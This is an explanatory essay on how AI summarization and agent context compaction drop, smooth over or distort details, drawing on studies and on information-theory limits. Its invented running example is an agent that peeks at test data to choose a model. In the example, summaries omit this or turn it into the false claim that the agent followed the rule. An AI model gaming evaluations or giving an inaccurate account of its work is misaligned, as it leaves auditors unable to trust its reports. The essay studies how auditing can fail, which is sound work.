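*P*(*W* | *y*) is the probability that an imagined reader assigns to the conclusion after seeing the summary. This reader fills any gaps with what usually happens. If the reader believes that 95% of agents compare their runs on validation data, leaving out that an agent did so loses only 5% of that conclusion's weight. Leaving out that an agent looked at the test data early loses 99% of the conclusion's weight if the reader believes that only 1% of agents do this. Omitting a departure from normal practice therefore loses a larger share of its weight than omitting something routine.

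Graves and colleagues also prove that a summarizer can estimate the probabilities from past reports and approach the lowest possible average loss. The weights must come from a source other than those reports. For any summary that someone might call optimal, some set of weights makes it optimal in their model.

### The same items for two readers

An invented example can show how much the weights matter. Suppose a summarizer has 60 tokens for the 23rd run and ranks the items in the log by this score:

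$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{chance that a reader wants the item} \times \text{value if wanted}}{\text{length in tokens}}$$

None of the numbers below come from a study. The chances and lengths are the same for both readers, and only the values differ.

| Item | Chance | Length | General reader: value | General reader: score | Auditor: value | Auditor: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and validation accuracy | 90% | 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.15 |
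| Change since the previous run | 60% | 20 | 6 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Crash and restart | 40% | 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Computer settings | 20% | 40 | 2 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Line about the test split | 5% | 25 | 2 | 0.004 | 200 | 0.40 |

The general reader gets the design, the accuracy and the latest change. The auditor gets the line about the test split instead of the latest change. That line has a high value of 200 because it could overturn the result of the whole experiment, while the other items concern a single run.

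A summarizer that knows the auditor's values can still drop the line if it misjudges the chance. If it estimates 0.5% instead of 5%, the line's score for the auditor falls to 0.04, so the line ranks fourth and no longer fits in the summary.

Dividing usefulness by length also encourages smoothing. The phrase "compared the runs on held-out data" is about a quarter as long as the original line, so a general reader who finds the two equally useful should prefer the phrase, which scores about four times as high.

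Language models do not fill in such a table, but researchers can train a model to estimate part of it. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system that looks for omissions in machine-written hospital summaries, defines a sentence's salience as the probability that a clinician would include its content. It learns this probability from clinicians' past summaries and separately checks whether the machine's summary covers the sentence. Keeping these steps separate distinguishes a deliberate omission from a mistake. But if clinicians usually leave out a kind of odd finding, the system will learn to give it low salience and will not report its absence.

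### What language models keep

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* shows directly how models rank information by having them summarize texts at shrinking lengths. The researchers tested 13 models, the newest from 2024, on 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 literature reviews from language technology papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. For each kind of text, they used GPT-4o to write questions that most such texts answer, then merged duplicates to leave 10 to 21 questions. Another model answered these questions from the full text and split its answers into single claims. A question's score at each length is the share of its claims that the summary supports.

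The models dropped information in a fairly fixed order. When summarizing clinical trials, they kept the topic and the condition being treated even in the shortest summaries, but dropped study design and statistical significance early. When a model summarized the same text five times, agreement between its choices of claims was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same developer did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other developers.

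This consistency is a drawback for an auditor, because a second summary from the same model will probably omit many of the same things, and one from a competitor's model may not be much more independent. Agreement declined slightly in longer summaries. The researchers suspect that each text has more moderately important topics than the extra space can hold, so one of these topics could appear in one summary and be missing from the next.

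The study also compared the models' choices with ratings from 18 experts, who scored the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The average correlation was weak, at 0.24, but the experts often disagreed with each other too. The table shows the correlations for the models whose individual results were published.

| Texts | Between two experts | Between a model's choices and an expert |
|---|---|---|
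| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| Literature reviews | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.31 |

These models agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, except on clinical trials, where the models did clearly worse. Some of the differences there would matter to an auditor. All three physicians rated the statistical results 5 out of 5, but the weight they received in the summaries was equivalent to 2.5. The trial's implications and recommendations received the equivalent of 4.6 in the summaries and 2.0 from the physicians. One physician thought readers should decide for themselves what a study implies.

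Astrophysics summaries largely omitted the limitations of a study. Their coverage of limitations corresponded to an importance rating of 1.1, while experts rated limitations 2.3 and the model, when asked directly, rated them 3.6. Across all models and texts, the correlation between models' importance ratings and the content of their summaries was only 0.33, so a model's ratings are a poor guide to what it will leave out.

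The ratings record what experts say matters, which may differ from what they would write. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five models, using the same models as judges. The human summaries won 70% to 95% of the comparisons. All the judges rated them higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while several models equalled or slightly exceeded them in coherence and conciseness. Because the model summaries are well written, a reader could easily assume that nothing important is missing.

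### Evidence that rarity is not enough

The salience study also contains evidence that models do not simply drop what is rare. Only 26% of the trial abstracts discuss adverse effects and 40% discuss biological markers, but both topics kept a consistent place in the summaries of abstracts that discussed them. The researchers conclude that how often a topic appears in a genre does not by itself predict its salience. Adverse effects can change how a drug is judged, so this result is encouraging for anyone who relies on summaries to find exceptions.

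The percentages are shares of abstracts that discuss a topic at all, regardless of how often each one mentions it. Abstracts in the study average 290 words, so one 15-word sentence on side effects makes up about 5% of an abstract. That is over a thousand times the share of the log taken up by the line about the test split. Medical writing also has a convention of reporting side effects, which the models have probably learned from their training data. Summaries of training logs have no comparable convention of mentioning every use of a data file.

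### Unusual opinions among a thousand

A public consultation is closer to a long log, since thousands of people may say similar things and a few say something different. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests 18 models on summarizing public consultations. For its study of minority opinions, 1,000 Americans wrote about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. The models summarized all 1,000 answers to each question together. The researchers trained a smaller model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each answer.

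The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who said yes. They also used a program that represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and looked for answers with few close neighbours. The program searched within each camp on the tariff question and within each topic on the AI question, so that it wouldn't just separate supporters from opponents. The outliers included someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race and someone who used AI to brew kombucha.

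Summaries represented both kinds of minority opinion less well than other opinions. For self-reported minorities, the gap in scores was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For outliers, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

Answers from people who felt they were in the minority overlapped little with answers that were actually unusual. Of all the answers in either group, less than 10% were in both. Many people who felt they were in the minority wrote tentative answers, such as that more data was needed, which were similar to many others. The researchers think summarizers overlook tentative answers because they are unclear, and unusual ones because the models concentrate on dominant patterns. For a log, this would mean that a summarizer can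 overlook an entry because of its hesitant wording as well as its unusual content.

The gaps are consistent but small, considering that the 18 models' overall scores range from 0.55 to 0.62. Unusual answers may also be harder for the scoring model to match with any summary, and the random groups don't rule this out. But the scores can also understate what is lost. A summary saying that people use AI for their hobbies partly represents the kombucha brewer, though no reader would learn about the kombucha.

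This tendency is stronger in some models than in others. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had models summarize conflicting film reviews. Some models, including GPT-5, gave a reasonable account of the disagreement, while others suggested a consensus that didn't exist. Results varied less between models when a program first worked out the balance of opinion on each aspect, such as plot or pacing, and the language model only put it into words. This helps when critics are divided, but a single dissenter among dozens would probably still disappear, because the program looks for the position that conflicts least with the reviews as a whole.

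Smoothing can affect tone as well as opinions. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists examined model-written summaries of people's life stories. The models underemphasized emotionally weighty events and described events more positively than the people had.

### Settlements in long legal cases

The models in these studies had to guess what readers would want. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) removed much of the guesswork by giving 12 models each legal case along with a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. The 100 civil rights cases ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The study compared each model's summary with one written by a legal expert.

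Even so, the summaries left out a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 66.6% of the checklist information in its summaries matching the experts' summaries, but its summaries contained only 55.3% of what the experts had included. For ten of the 12 models, the first figure was at least 10 points higher than the second, so omission was a bigger problem than fabrication.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's matching score, from 0 to 1, was 0.97 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for the three items about settlements. The top five models also scored below 0.2 on related cases and on the monitoring of court orders.

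Only eight of the 100 cases in this collection have settlement terms, so the scores for them are based on little data. Settlements are also rare within a case. The parties appear throughout the documents, but a settlement usually appears only near the end. For models whose context windows were too small, the researchers cut text from the end of each document, which may have removed some settlements. This can't explain the low scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose window had room for every case.

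A settlement is an important part of a lawsuit, and the models had instructions to look for one, so their problem was at least partly in finding the information or retaining it while writing. They also wrote less than they could have. For the longest cases, the experts' summaries averaged about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote only 500 to 800.

Dou and colleagues then had a model read each case in chunks of 16,000 tokens and update the checklist after each chunk, with a separate request for every item. This method recovered more of the information in the experts' summaries than the summaries of the top five models did, raising recall by an average of 28.2 percentage points, or 60%. The gains were 45.9 points for related cases and 36.6 for settlements, but only 13.9 for basic facts such as the filing date.

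Reading in smaller pieces explains only part of the difference, since the output was a checklist instead of a summary and didn't need to be short or readable. The method also collected too much, keeping wrong entries from one chunk to the next and filling in items that the experts had left blank. In a separate test of checklist extraction, the best chunk-by-chunk system had a combined score of 38.8, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 reading the whole case at once for each item. An auditor with time to check for false entries may accept some in return for fewer omissions.

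### What makes an item easy to drop

The crash and the look at the test data each happen once in the invented log, so rarity can't explain why a summarizer is much more likely to report the crash. Several other properties probably explain the difference, although none of these studies varied them one at a time.

A summarizer is more likely to drop a fact that the record mentions only once. Suppose it has a 10% chance of keeping a certain fact each time a chunk mentions it. If ten chunks mention the fact and the choices are independent, the chance that at least one first-pass summary keeps it rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The settlements suggest that in a very long record, even an important fact can be lost if it appears only once, late in the record. Adverse effects in a short abstract did not have this problem.

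A summarizer is also more likely to keep an item that belongs to the main story. The crash interrupts the sequence of runs, so an account of what happened has to explain it. The agent's look at the test data doesn't interrupt anything, and the log would still make sense without that line, just as the reports on Iraq made sense without the sentence that began with "Nevertheless".

The author of a record can signal that something is important. Software does this with error messages, and medical researchers often do it by giving side effects their own sentence. The agent in the log, however, describes its use of the test split as an ordinary step, perhaps because it saw no problem. An instruction that a user gives once at the start of a session can be just as inconspicuous, and agents sometimes lose such instructions in compaction. Anyone who wants to hide something will avoid marking it, so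 an auditor can't rely on this signal to find deliberate concealment.

Finally, some items, including the line about the test split, are recognizable as important only with knowledge from outside the passage. A current language model can explain the rule against choosing a model on test data if asked. But to keep the line, it has to apply the rule without being asked, while summarizing 10,000 tokens of routine work for a reader whose question it may not have been given.

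## What a summary loses when the question comes later

A summarizer that applied the rule about test data without being prompted could have kept the line from the 23rd run, and better models will probably keep more lines like it. But skill can't solve the whole problem, because a short text can hold the answers to only a limited number of questions, and a summarizer usually has to finish writing before anyone asks one. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey, sets limits that hold for every summarizer, human or machine.

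### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes/no question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and a question with a nearly certain answer has much less. Write *H*(*A*) for the uncertainty about an answer *A*, and *H*(*A* | *X*) for the uncertainty that remains after reading a record *X*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines the *mutual information* of the two as the difference:

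$$I(A;X) = H(A) - H(A \mid X)$$

Now suppose a summarizer writes a summary *Z* from the record alone, with no other source of information about the answer. The data processing inequality then applies:

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;X)$$

In words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the record did. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives a form of the inequality that shows the size of the loss:

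$$I(A;X) - I(A;Z) = I(A;X \mid Z)$$

The right-hand side is what someone who already has the summary could still learn from the record.

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the agent in the invented training log did or didn't look at the test data early. The full log settles the question, so it provides one bit. If the summarizer would have written the same summary for a log without the line, the summary provides none of that bit. Smoothing loses most of it. For example, suppose the summarizer writes "compared the runs on held-out data" for 90% of logs that contain such a line and for 60% of logs that don't. On seeing the phrase, the auditor should raise the probability of an early look from 50% to only 60%. Averaged over summaries with and without the phrase, the auditor gains about 0.09 bits.

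Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, apply the inequality to AI systems that store condensed notes for later use. They argue that the loss is especially harmful there because the notes are written before anyone knows what questions they will be used to answer. They expect the lost details to include exact values, units, timestamps and rejected options.

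The inequality doesn't require any loss for a particular question, since a summary can keep the whole bit about the test data. It also assumes that the reader uses the text perfectly. A real model may answer better from a good summary than from a long log full of similar statements, even though the log contains more information.

### Selecting items and writing summaries

The inequality does not determine how long a summary has to be. Tirmazi and colleagues study this by treating compaction as a game against someone who will ask a question later. They divide the agent's context into *items*, such as error messages, decisions and instructions, each of which takes up space.

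In the *Context Selection Game*, an adversary first fixes the items. A selector then keeps some of them, up to a size limit called the budget. A question arrives only after that, and the selector gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the kept items answer it. The error is 1 minus the score.

In the *Context Generation Game*, a *condenser* writes a message, and an *interpreter* answers the question from that message alone. The message can be anything that fits the budget, including words that appear nowhere in the record. In an agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex compacts this way. A message-trimming tool from the software company LangChain only selects text from the record, and Anthropic's Claude Code combines selection with summarization.

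The question may come from a known distribution, and the error is then an average over likely records and questions. Or an adversary may choose the record and the question without seeing what the player kept, so the player has to keep the error low for every record and question.

Selecting items from a record can take more space than writing a new summary of it. Suppose a record may contain any combination of 1,024 possible items, each 10 bits long, and the later question asks which items it contained. A condenser can send one yes/no mark per possible item, or 1,024 bits. A selector that must never err needs room for all 1,024 items, or 10,240 bits. It has to make a different selection for each possible record, and there are exactly as many possible selections as records. It therefore has to use every selection, including the one that contains all the items, which only a record with all the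 items can produce.

### The shortest sufficient message

Computer scientists have studied a very similar problem for decades. In it, Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his question, and Bob answers from the message. The *one-way communication complexity* of the problem is the fewest bits Alice can send while keeping Bob's error rate below a chosen limit.

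Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this number is also the smallest budget that suffices in the generation game, for the same questions and error rate. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any condenser and interpreter. Let Alice follow the condenser's procedure and Bob the interpreter's. They produce the same message and the same answer, so the message is equally long and the errors are identical.
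2. Take any strategy for Alice and Bob. Use Alice's part as a condenser and Bob's part as an interpreter. Again, the lengths and errors are identical.
3. If the strategies involve chance, let both parties see the same coin flips. The first two steps apply to every outcome of the flips, so the average errors are equal too.
4. Every strategy for one problem therefore has an equally short and accurate counterpart for the other, and the shortest sufficient messages have the same length.

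The two problems differ only in their names, so known results about Alice and Bob also apply to summaries.

One such result concerns questions with very short answers, which might seem cheap to prepare for. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a minimum error rate for a summary of *B* bits when a reader asks a question *Q* with answer *Y*:

$$P_{error} \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2(\text{number of possible answers})}$$

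For a yes/no question, *H*(*Y* | *Q*) is at most 1, so the numerator is never positive and the formula rules nothing out. The difficulty comes from the number of different questions the reader might ask.

Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) show this with a problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of *n* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If Bob must never be wrong, Alice has to send *n* bits, even though he needs only one. With *n* − 1 bits she has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible messages for 2ⁿ possible strings, so at least two strings share a message. If Bob wants a bit where those two strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. Tolerating errors doesn't help much. If the string is random and at least 300 bits long, and the message is a tenth of its length, Bob is wrong at least one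 time in eight on average.

If Bob could speak first, he would send the position, and Alice would need to reply with only one bit. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about recurrent language models, which read a text from start to finish and carry forward a fixed-size memory, much like a running summary. Such a model has to remember one fact if the question comes before the document and all the facts if it comes after. In one experiment, small models read two lists of numbers and had to find the number that appeared in both. They did better when the shorter list came first, and the difference tended to be larger in models with less memory.

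Arora and colleagues also gave 16 models the document and question twice, so that the question came before the second copy of the document. This raised scores by an average of 11.0 percentage points across six tasks. But the two ordinary transformers among the models, which have no fixed-size memory, improved by 8.6 and 10.0 points, so limited memory can't explain most of the gain.

Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, calculated the best possible results for compressing short binary strings. A compressor that knew the question could make considerably fewer errors at the same length. Of the methods they tested, only one did better than the best possible compressor that doesn't know the question. That method used the question and adjusted its output length to each prompt.

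### Looking up software packages later

Tirmazi and colleagues give an example from software security. An agent scans a program and records the outside packages the program depends on. After compaction, the user asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with known vulnerabilities.

The list could contain just one package, and it could be any package. To answer correctly every time, the compacted context must therefore distinguish every possible package that is in the recorded set from every one that isn't. That amounts to knowing the whole set. If each package has an *m*-bit name, there are 2ᵐ possible packages, and identifying a set of *N* of them takes

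$$\log_2 \binom{2^m}{N} \ge N(m - \log_2 N) \text{ bits}$$

For 1,000 packages with 64-bit names, this is at least 54,000 bits. A plain list of the names takes 64,000 bits, which is slightly more because the list also records their order.

An auditor can face the same problem. Suppose that months after the 40 training runs, the publisher of the plant photographs announces that one of its image files had the wrong labels. The auditor wants to know whether the agent trained on that file. Nothing about the file was unusual when the agent loaded it, so nothing prompted the summarizer to single it out. The auditor could answer the question reliably only from a summary that identified every file, and for a large dataset that summary would be almost as long as the list of files.

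### Bloom filters

A program can save space if it may sometimes give a wrong answer. The standard tool is a *Bloom filter*, which Burton Howard Bloom devised in 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at 0, along with several hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn any name into a position in the row. To add a name, the program sets the bits at that name's positions to 1. To check a name, it looks at the same positions. If any of them is 0, the name is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, the name is probably in the set, but other names may have set those bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a member, but it sometimes raises a false alarm. With *B* bits for *N* names and a good choice of settings, the false alarm rate is about

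$$\varepsilon = e^{-(\ln 2)^2 B/N}$$

About 9.6 bits per name are enough for a false-alarm rate of 1%, however long the names are, so the 1,000 packages would need 9,600 bits instead of 54,000. But false alarms add up when the user checks many packages. If a vulnerability list includes 100 packages that the program doesn't use, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep this chance at 1% for a list of 10,000 such packages, the filter needs about 29 bits per stored name.

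A filter for a list of 10,000 packages would take only about half the space of an exact record, and anyone with the original list of dependencies could check each alarm. Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that a filter offers no real saving, but they base this on the worst case, in which the list is as long as the number of possible packages.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues then tested how Anthropic's commercial compaction endpoint handles this kind of question, using Claude Opus 4.8. In each of three runs, they put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the model's context. They chose the addresses at random from a public collection of malicious and ordinary sites. Many of the addresses share domains and patterns, which makes them easier to compress than random text.

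The researchers told the model that the original messages would disappear and that its only later task would be to decide whether a given address had been in the set. They asked it to minimize wrong answers and let it use any representation. After compaction, they asked about 100 addresses from the set and 100 others from the same collection, each in a separate request. They also asked the same questions with the full list still in context.

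The table shows the results, with the error rate of a Bloom filter of the same size for comparison.

| Run | Size in kilobits | Outsiders accepted | Members rejected | Error rate | Bloom filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.3 | 4% | 97% | 0.505 | 0.32 |
| Second | 13.6 | 28% | 79% | 0.535 | 0.32 |
| Third | 14.8 | 48% | 63% | 0.555 | 0.31 |
| No compaction | 7,280 | 0% | 4% | 0.02 | – |

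Guessing on 200 questions gives an expected error rate of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so all three runs are consistent with guessing. The low error rate without compaction shows that the model could do the task when it had the list.

The Bloom filter's figure in the first run follows from the formula. The filter had 14,300 bits for 15,000 addresses, or 0.953 bits each, which gives a false alarm rate of *e*^(−0.48 × 0.953), or 0.63. Only half the questions were about addresses outside the set, so the overall error rate is half that, or 0.32.

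A Bloom filter isn't quite the best possible method. No method that always recognizes members could get below about 0.26 at this size. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove a more general limit for methods that may also miss members. If *a* is the share of members a method rejects and *b* is the share of outsiders it accepts, the bits it needs per member are at least

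$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}$$

This limit applies when the set is a tiny fraction of everything a question could name. At 0.953 bits per address, the lowest possible error rate is about 0.22. Even a perfect summarizer would have made many mistakes with so little space, but far fewer than the endpoint did.

The model described the kinds of addresses in the set rather than encoding the addresses themselves. Its summaries mention fake PayPal pages, files that spread malware, family history sites and pages about Montreal and hockey. These descriptions would help a reader tell the set from a list of cooking blogs, but they didn't help here because the addresses outside the set came from the same collection and fitted the descriptions equally well. Similarly, a general description of a training log can be accurate and still fit the log equally well with or without the line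 about the test split.

Copying addresses wouldn't have worked either. They average about 485 bits each, so a summary of this size could hold only about 29 of the 15,000. To do much better, the model would have had to write something like the bits of a Bloom filter and then use them correctly when answering. Tirmazi and colleagues consider it an open question whether a language model can do that reliably.

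All three of the model's summaries included a warning that its answers would be unreliable, and one included the words "I will have to guess". An auditor who read such a warning would know to go back to the record. The warning was easy to give here because the instructions specified the later questions. When the questions aren't specified, a model can't identify which of its omissions will matter.

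The experiment covers one endpoint, one model and one unusually demanding task, and Tirmazi and colleagues note that other models, prompts or later versions may do better. But the problem isn't unique to this endpoint. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), various models compacted the context of agents doing search, coding and office tasks to 10% of its length, and scores on the remaining work ranged from 46.0% to 68.5%.

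### How far the limit reaches

The theorem covers a single compaction. Later compactions can only remove more of the original information, but Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors grow. They also leave open the case where the questioner sees the summary before choosing a question, as many auditors do. Because an auditor can ignore the summary when choosing a question, the summary length needed in the worst case is at least the theorem's figure, and may well be larger.

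The theorem gives the number of bits that a set of questions requires, but it doesn't determine which items disappear first when a summary is too short. The summarizer could drop the validation scores or the line about the test split, depending on the preferences it learned in training.

Short summaries are enough when the questions are few and predictable. If an auditor will ask one of 50 known yes/no questions, 50 bits can hold all the answers, however long the record is. Recording rare events takes even less space per question. Suppose an auditor has a list of 1,000 possible irregularities and may ask about any of them in any of the 40 runs, which makes 40,000 yes/no questions. If each irregularity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given run, independently of the others, the log will contain four on average. An efficient code would record all 40,000 answers in about 59 bits on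 average. In plain English, four sentences as long as the line about the test split would take 100 tokens, a tenth of the final summary.

Looking at the test data before choosing a model would be on any such list, because the rule against it is well known. No information-theoretic limit therefore prevents a 1,000-token summary from including that line. The file with the wrong labels is a harder case because no one could have put it on a list before the publisher's announcement. To find it, the auditor needs either a summary that identifies every file or the record itself.

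## What repeated rewriting does to a detail

Even if the final summary has room for the line about the test split, the line has to remain through three rewrites to reach the auditor. In the second and third, the model's only input is its previous summary. Each rewrite may keep the line, drop it, make it vaguer or change its meaning.

### Three ways to lose the line

The table shows three invented versions of the line as each passes through the summary tree. In the original, the agent loaded the test split to compare the runs so far, and it will choose the best model once run 40 finishes.

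| Pass | Omitted | Smoothed | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one chunk | Run 23 reached 79% on the validation set. | The agent compared the runs so far on held-out data. | The agent will load the test split once run 40 finishes. |
| 2, runs 21 to 27 | Larger models brought small gains. | The agent regularly compared runs on held-out data. | The agent is saving the test split for the end. |
| 3, the whole log | The best of 40 models reached 83% on the test data. | The agent used held-out data to choose among 40 models. | The agent did not open the test data until it had chosen a model. |

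The omitted version gives the auditor a score but doesn't explain how the agent got it. In the smoothed version, the first sentence is true but vague, and the second pass turns a single event into a habit. The fabrication starts with a small error, when the model attaches "once run 40 finishes" to the wrong half of the sentence. Two passes later, the auditor reads that the agent followed the rule it broke.

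### The survival calculation

Suppose the line has the same probability *r* of coming through each pass intact, whatever happened in the passes before. Its chance of surviving *k* passes is then *r* multiplied by itself *k* times:

$$P(\text{survives } k \text{ passes}) = r^k$$

A summary tree for the invented log takes three passes, but a running summary takes many more. If the model builds the running summary from the same 60 chunks, it has to include the line at chunk 34 and then keep it through the remaining 26 updates.

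| Chance per pass | Summary tree, 3 passes | Running summary, 27 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 76% |

The comparison makes the running summary look somewhat worse than it is. A merge in the tree cuts its input to a tenth or a sixth of its length, while an update only has to cut enough old text to make room for the new chunk. A detail is therefore probably more likely to survive one update than one merge.

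The passes of a tree can also differ in risk. If the line has a 20% chance of surviving the first pass and a 90% chance of surviving each of the two later merges, its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16%. Perfect merges would raise that only to 20%, so most of the possible improvement is in the first pass.

The formula can also mislead when applied to an average, because some details survive rewriting better than others. Suppose half the details in a record always survive and the other half have a 50% chance of surviving each pass. After one pass, 75% are left. Applying the formula to that average gives 42% after three passes, but the true figure is 56%, because the durable details make up a growing share of what is left. The measured losses therefore slow down, even though each detail's chance of surviving a pass stays the same.

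### Fast losses, then a plateau

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) observed a slowdown of this kind in *Lost Before Translation*. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details, such as names, dates, percentages and hedges. They gave the article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 such chains.

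On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) remained after 100 steps. The chains lost about two-thirds of the details in the first 20 steps, and the number then settled near nine. If details had been lost at a constant rate, with 98.9% surviving each step, about 21 would have remained after step 20.

The name of the city survived in every chain, while the vote count survived in 30%. Half of the hedges were gone after one step. Ending the chain with an instruction to present the text to a human reader restored almost none of the lost material.

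The model had no length limit in this experiment, so it had little reason to keep cutting once it had reduced the article to the 50 or so words it treated as important. A summary tree limits length at every level, so a detail that survives the first pass can still be cut in a later one.

### When later passes are harsher

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found that losses grew after the first pass. They placed 20 unusual project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, each mentioned once, in passing. One was a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. A Claude model summarized the conversation, and after more work it summarized again, then a third time. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

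| Round | Total compression | Constraints kept | Share of the previous round's constraints kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 74% |

If each round had kept 91% of the remaining constraints, three-quarters would have survived all three. The amount of shortening can't explain the difference, because the first round shortened the text ninefold and the others less than twofold each. A likely reason is that the model could remove small talk and repetition in the first round, but in the second it had to choose among details it had already kept while also making room for new work.

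The line about the test split faces a similar change. It makes up 0.25% of the input in the first pass (25 of 10,000 tokens) and, if the model copies it exactly, 0.25% in the second. But it competes for space in the summary with routine log entries in the first pass and with the highlights of nine other chunks in the second.

Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments suggests that such competition matters. They sent arguments about housing policy and a campus speaker through the same kind of chain, either alone or with three others on the same issue, and measured how many of each argument's key terms remained. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its terms alone and 14% with the others. An argument about a university's reputation kept 38% alone and 15% with the others. But the free speech argument, which the researchers had classed as strong, kept more of its terms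 with the others (27%) than alone (18%). Across all eight arguments, the weak ones lost more to competition than the strong ones did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A detail can also become easier to lose as its position in the summary changes. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a fact about a favourite skincare brand stayed in a growing summary for 30 sessions but gradually moved toward the end, where the length limit then cut it off.

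Survival rates also vary between models. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studies models that discuss a topic over several rounds, and in several settings GPT-4.1 lost more facts than Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 did. When the researchers asked each model to briefly describe 100 news articles, GPT-4.1's descriptions averaged 87 words, compared with 146 for Gemini 3 and 133 for Qwen 3.5. Its brevity may explain part of its losses, though the researchers don't claim to have shown this.

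Zahn and Chana found even larger differences when they had four models condense lists of drug measurements to half their length. Afterwards, Claude Opus answered 80% of questions about single measurements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25%, Sonnet 4.6 answered 10% and GPT-5.4 answered none. The exact figures are unreliable, since GPT-5.4 answered 20% when the lists were compressed more heavily, to a fifth of their length. But no single value of *r* could describe all four models.

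### Smoothing in summaries of research

These experiments mostly count a detail as present or absent. Smoothing leaves a trace of the detail in the text, so researchers have to compare wording. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, did this for 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

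- from a limited group to a whole category, as when "the patients in this trial" becomes "patients"
- from the past tense to the present, as when a treatment that "reduced" pain now "reduces" it
- from a finding to a recommendation.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

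The next table shows how often the newer models changed the scope of the conclusions in 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so a model could introduce one in at most 80.

| Model | Broader than the abstract | Broader, when told to avoid inaccuracies | Narrower than the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% | 3% |
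| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% | 3% |

Four models in the table also received an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Three broadened more conclusions with the instruction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened fewer. The researchers don't know why. A low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, was associated with fewer broad conclusions. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with medical experts' summaries of the same articles, written for a journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

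Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary made a broader claim than its source, not whether the evidence supported that claim, so the broader claim could still be true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and models differ enough that current ones could broaden claims at quite different rates.

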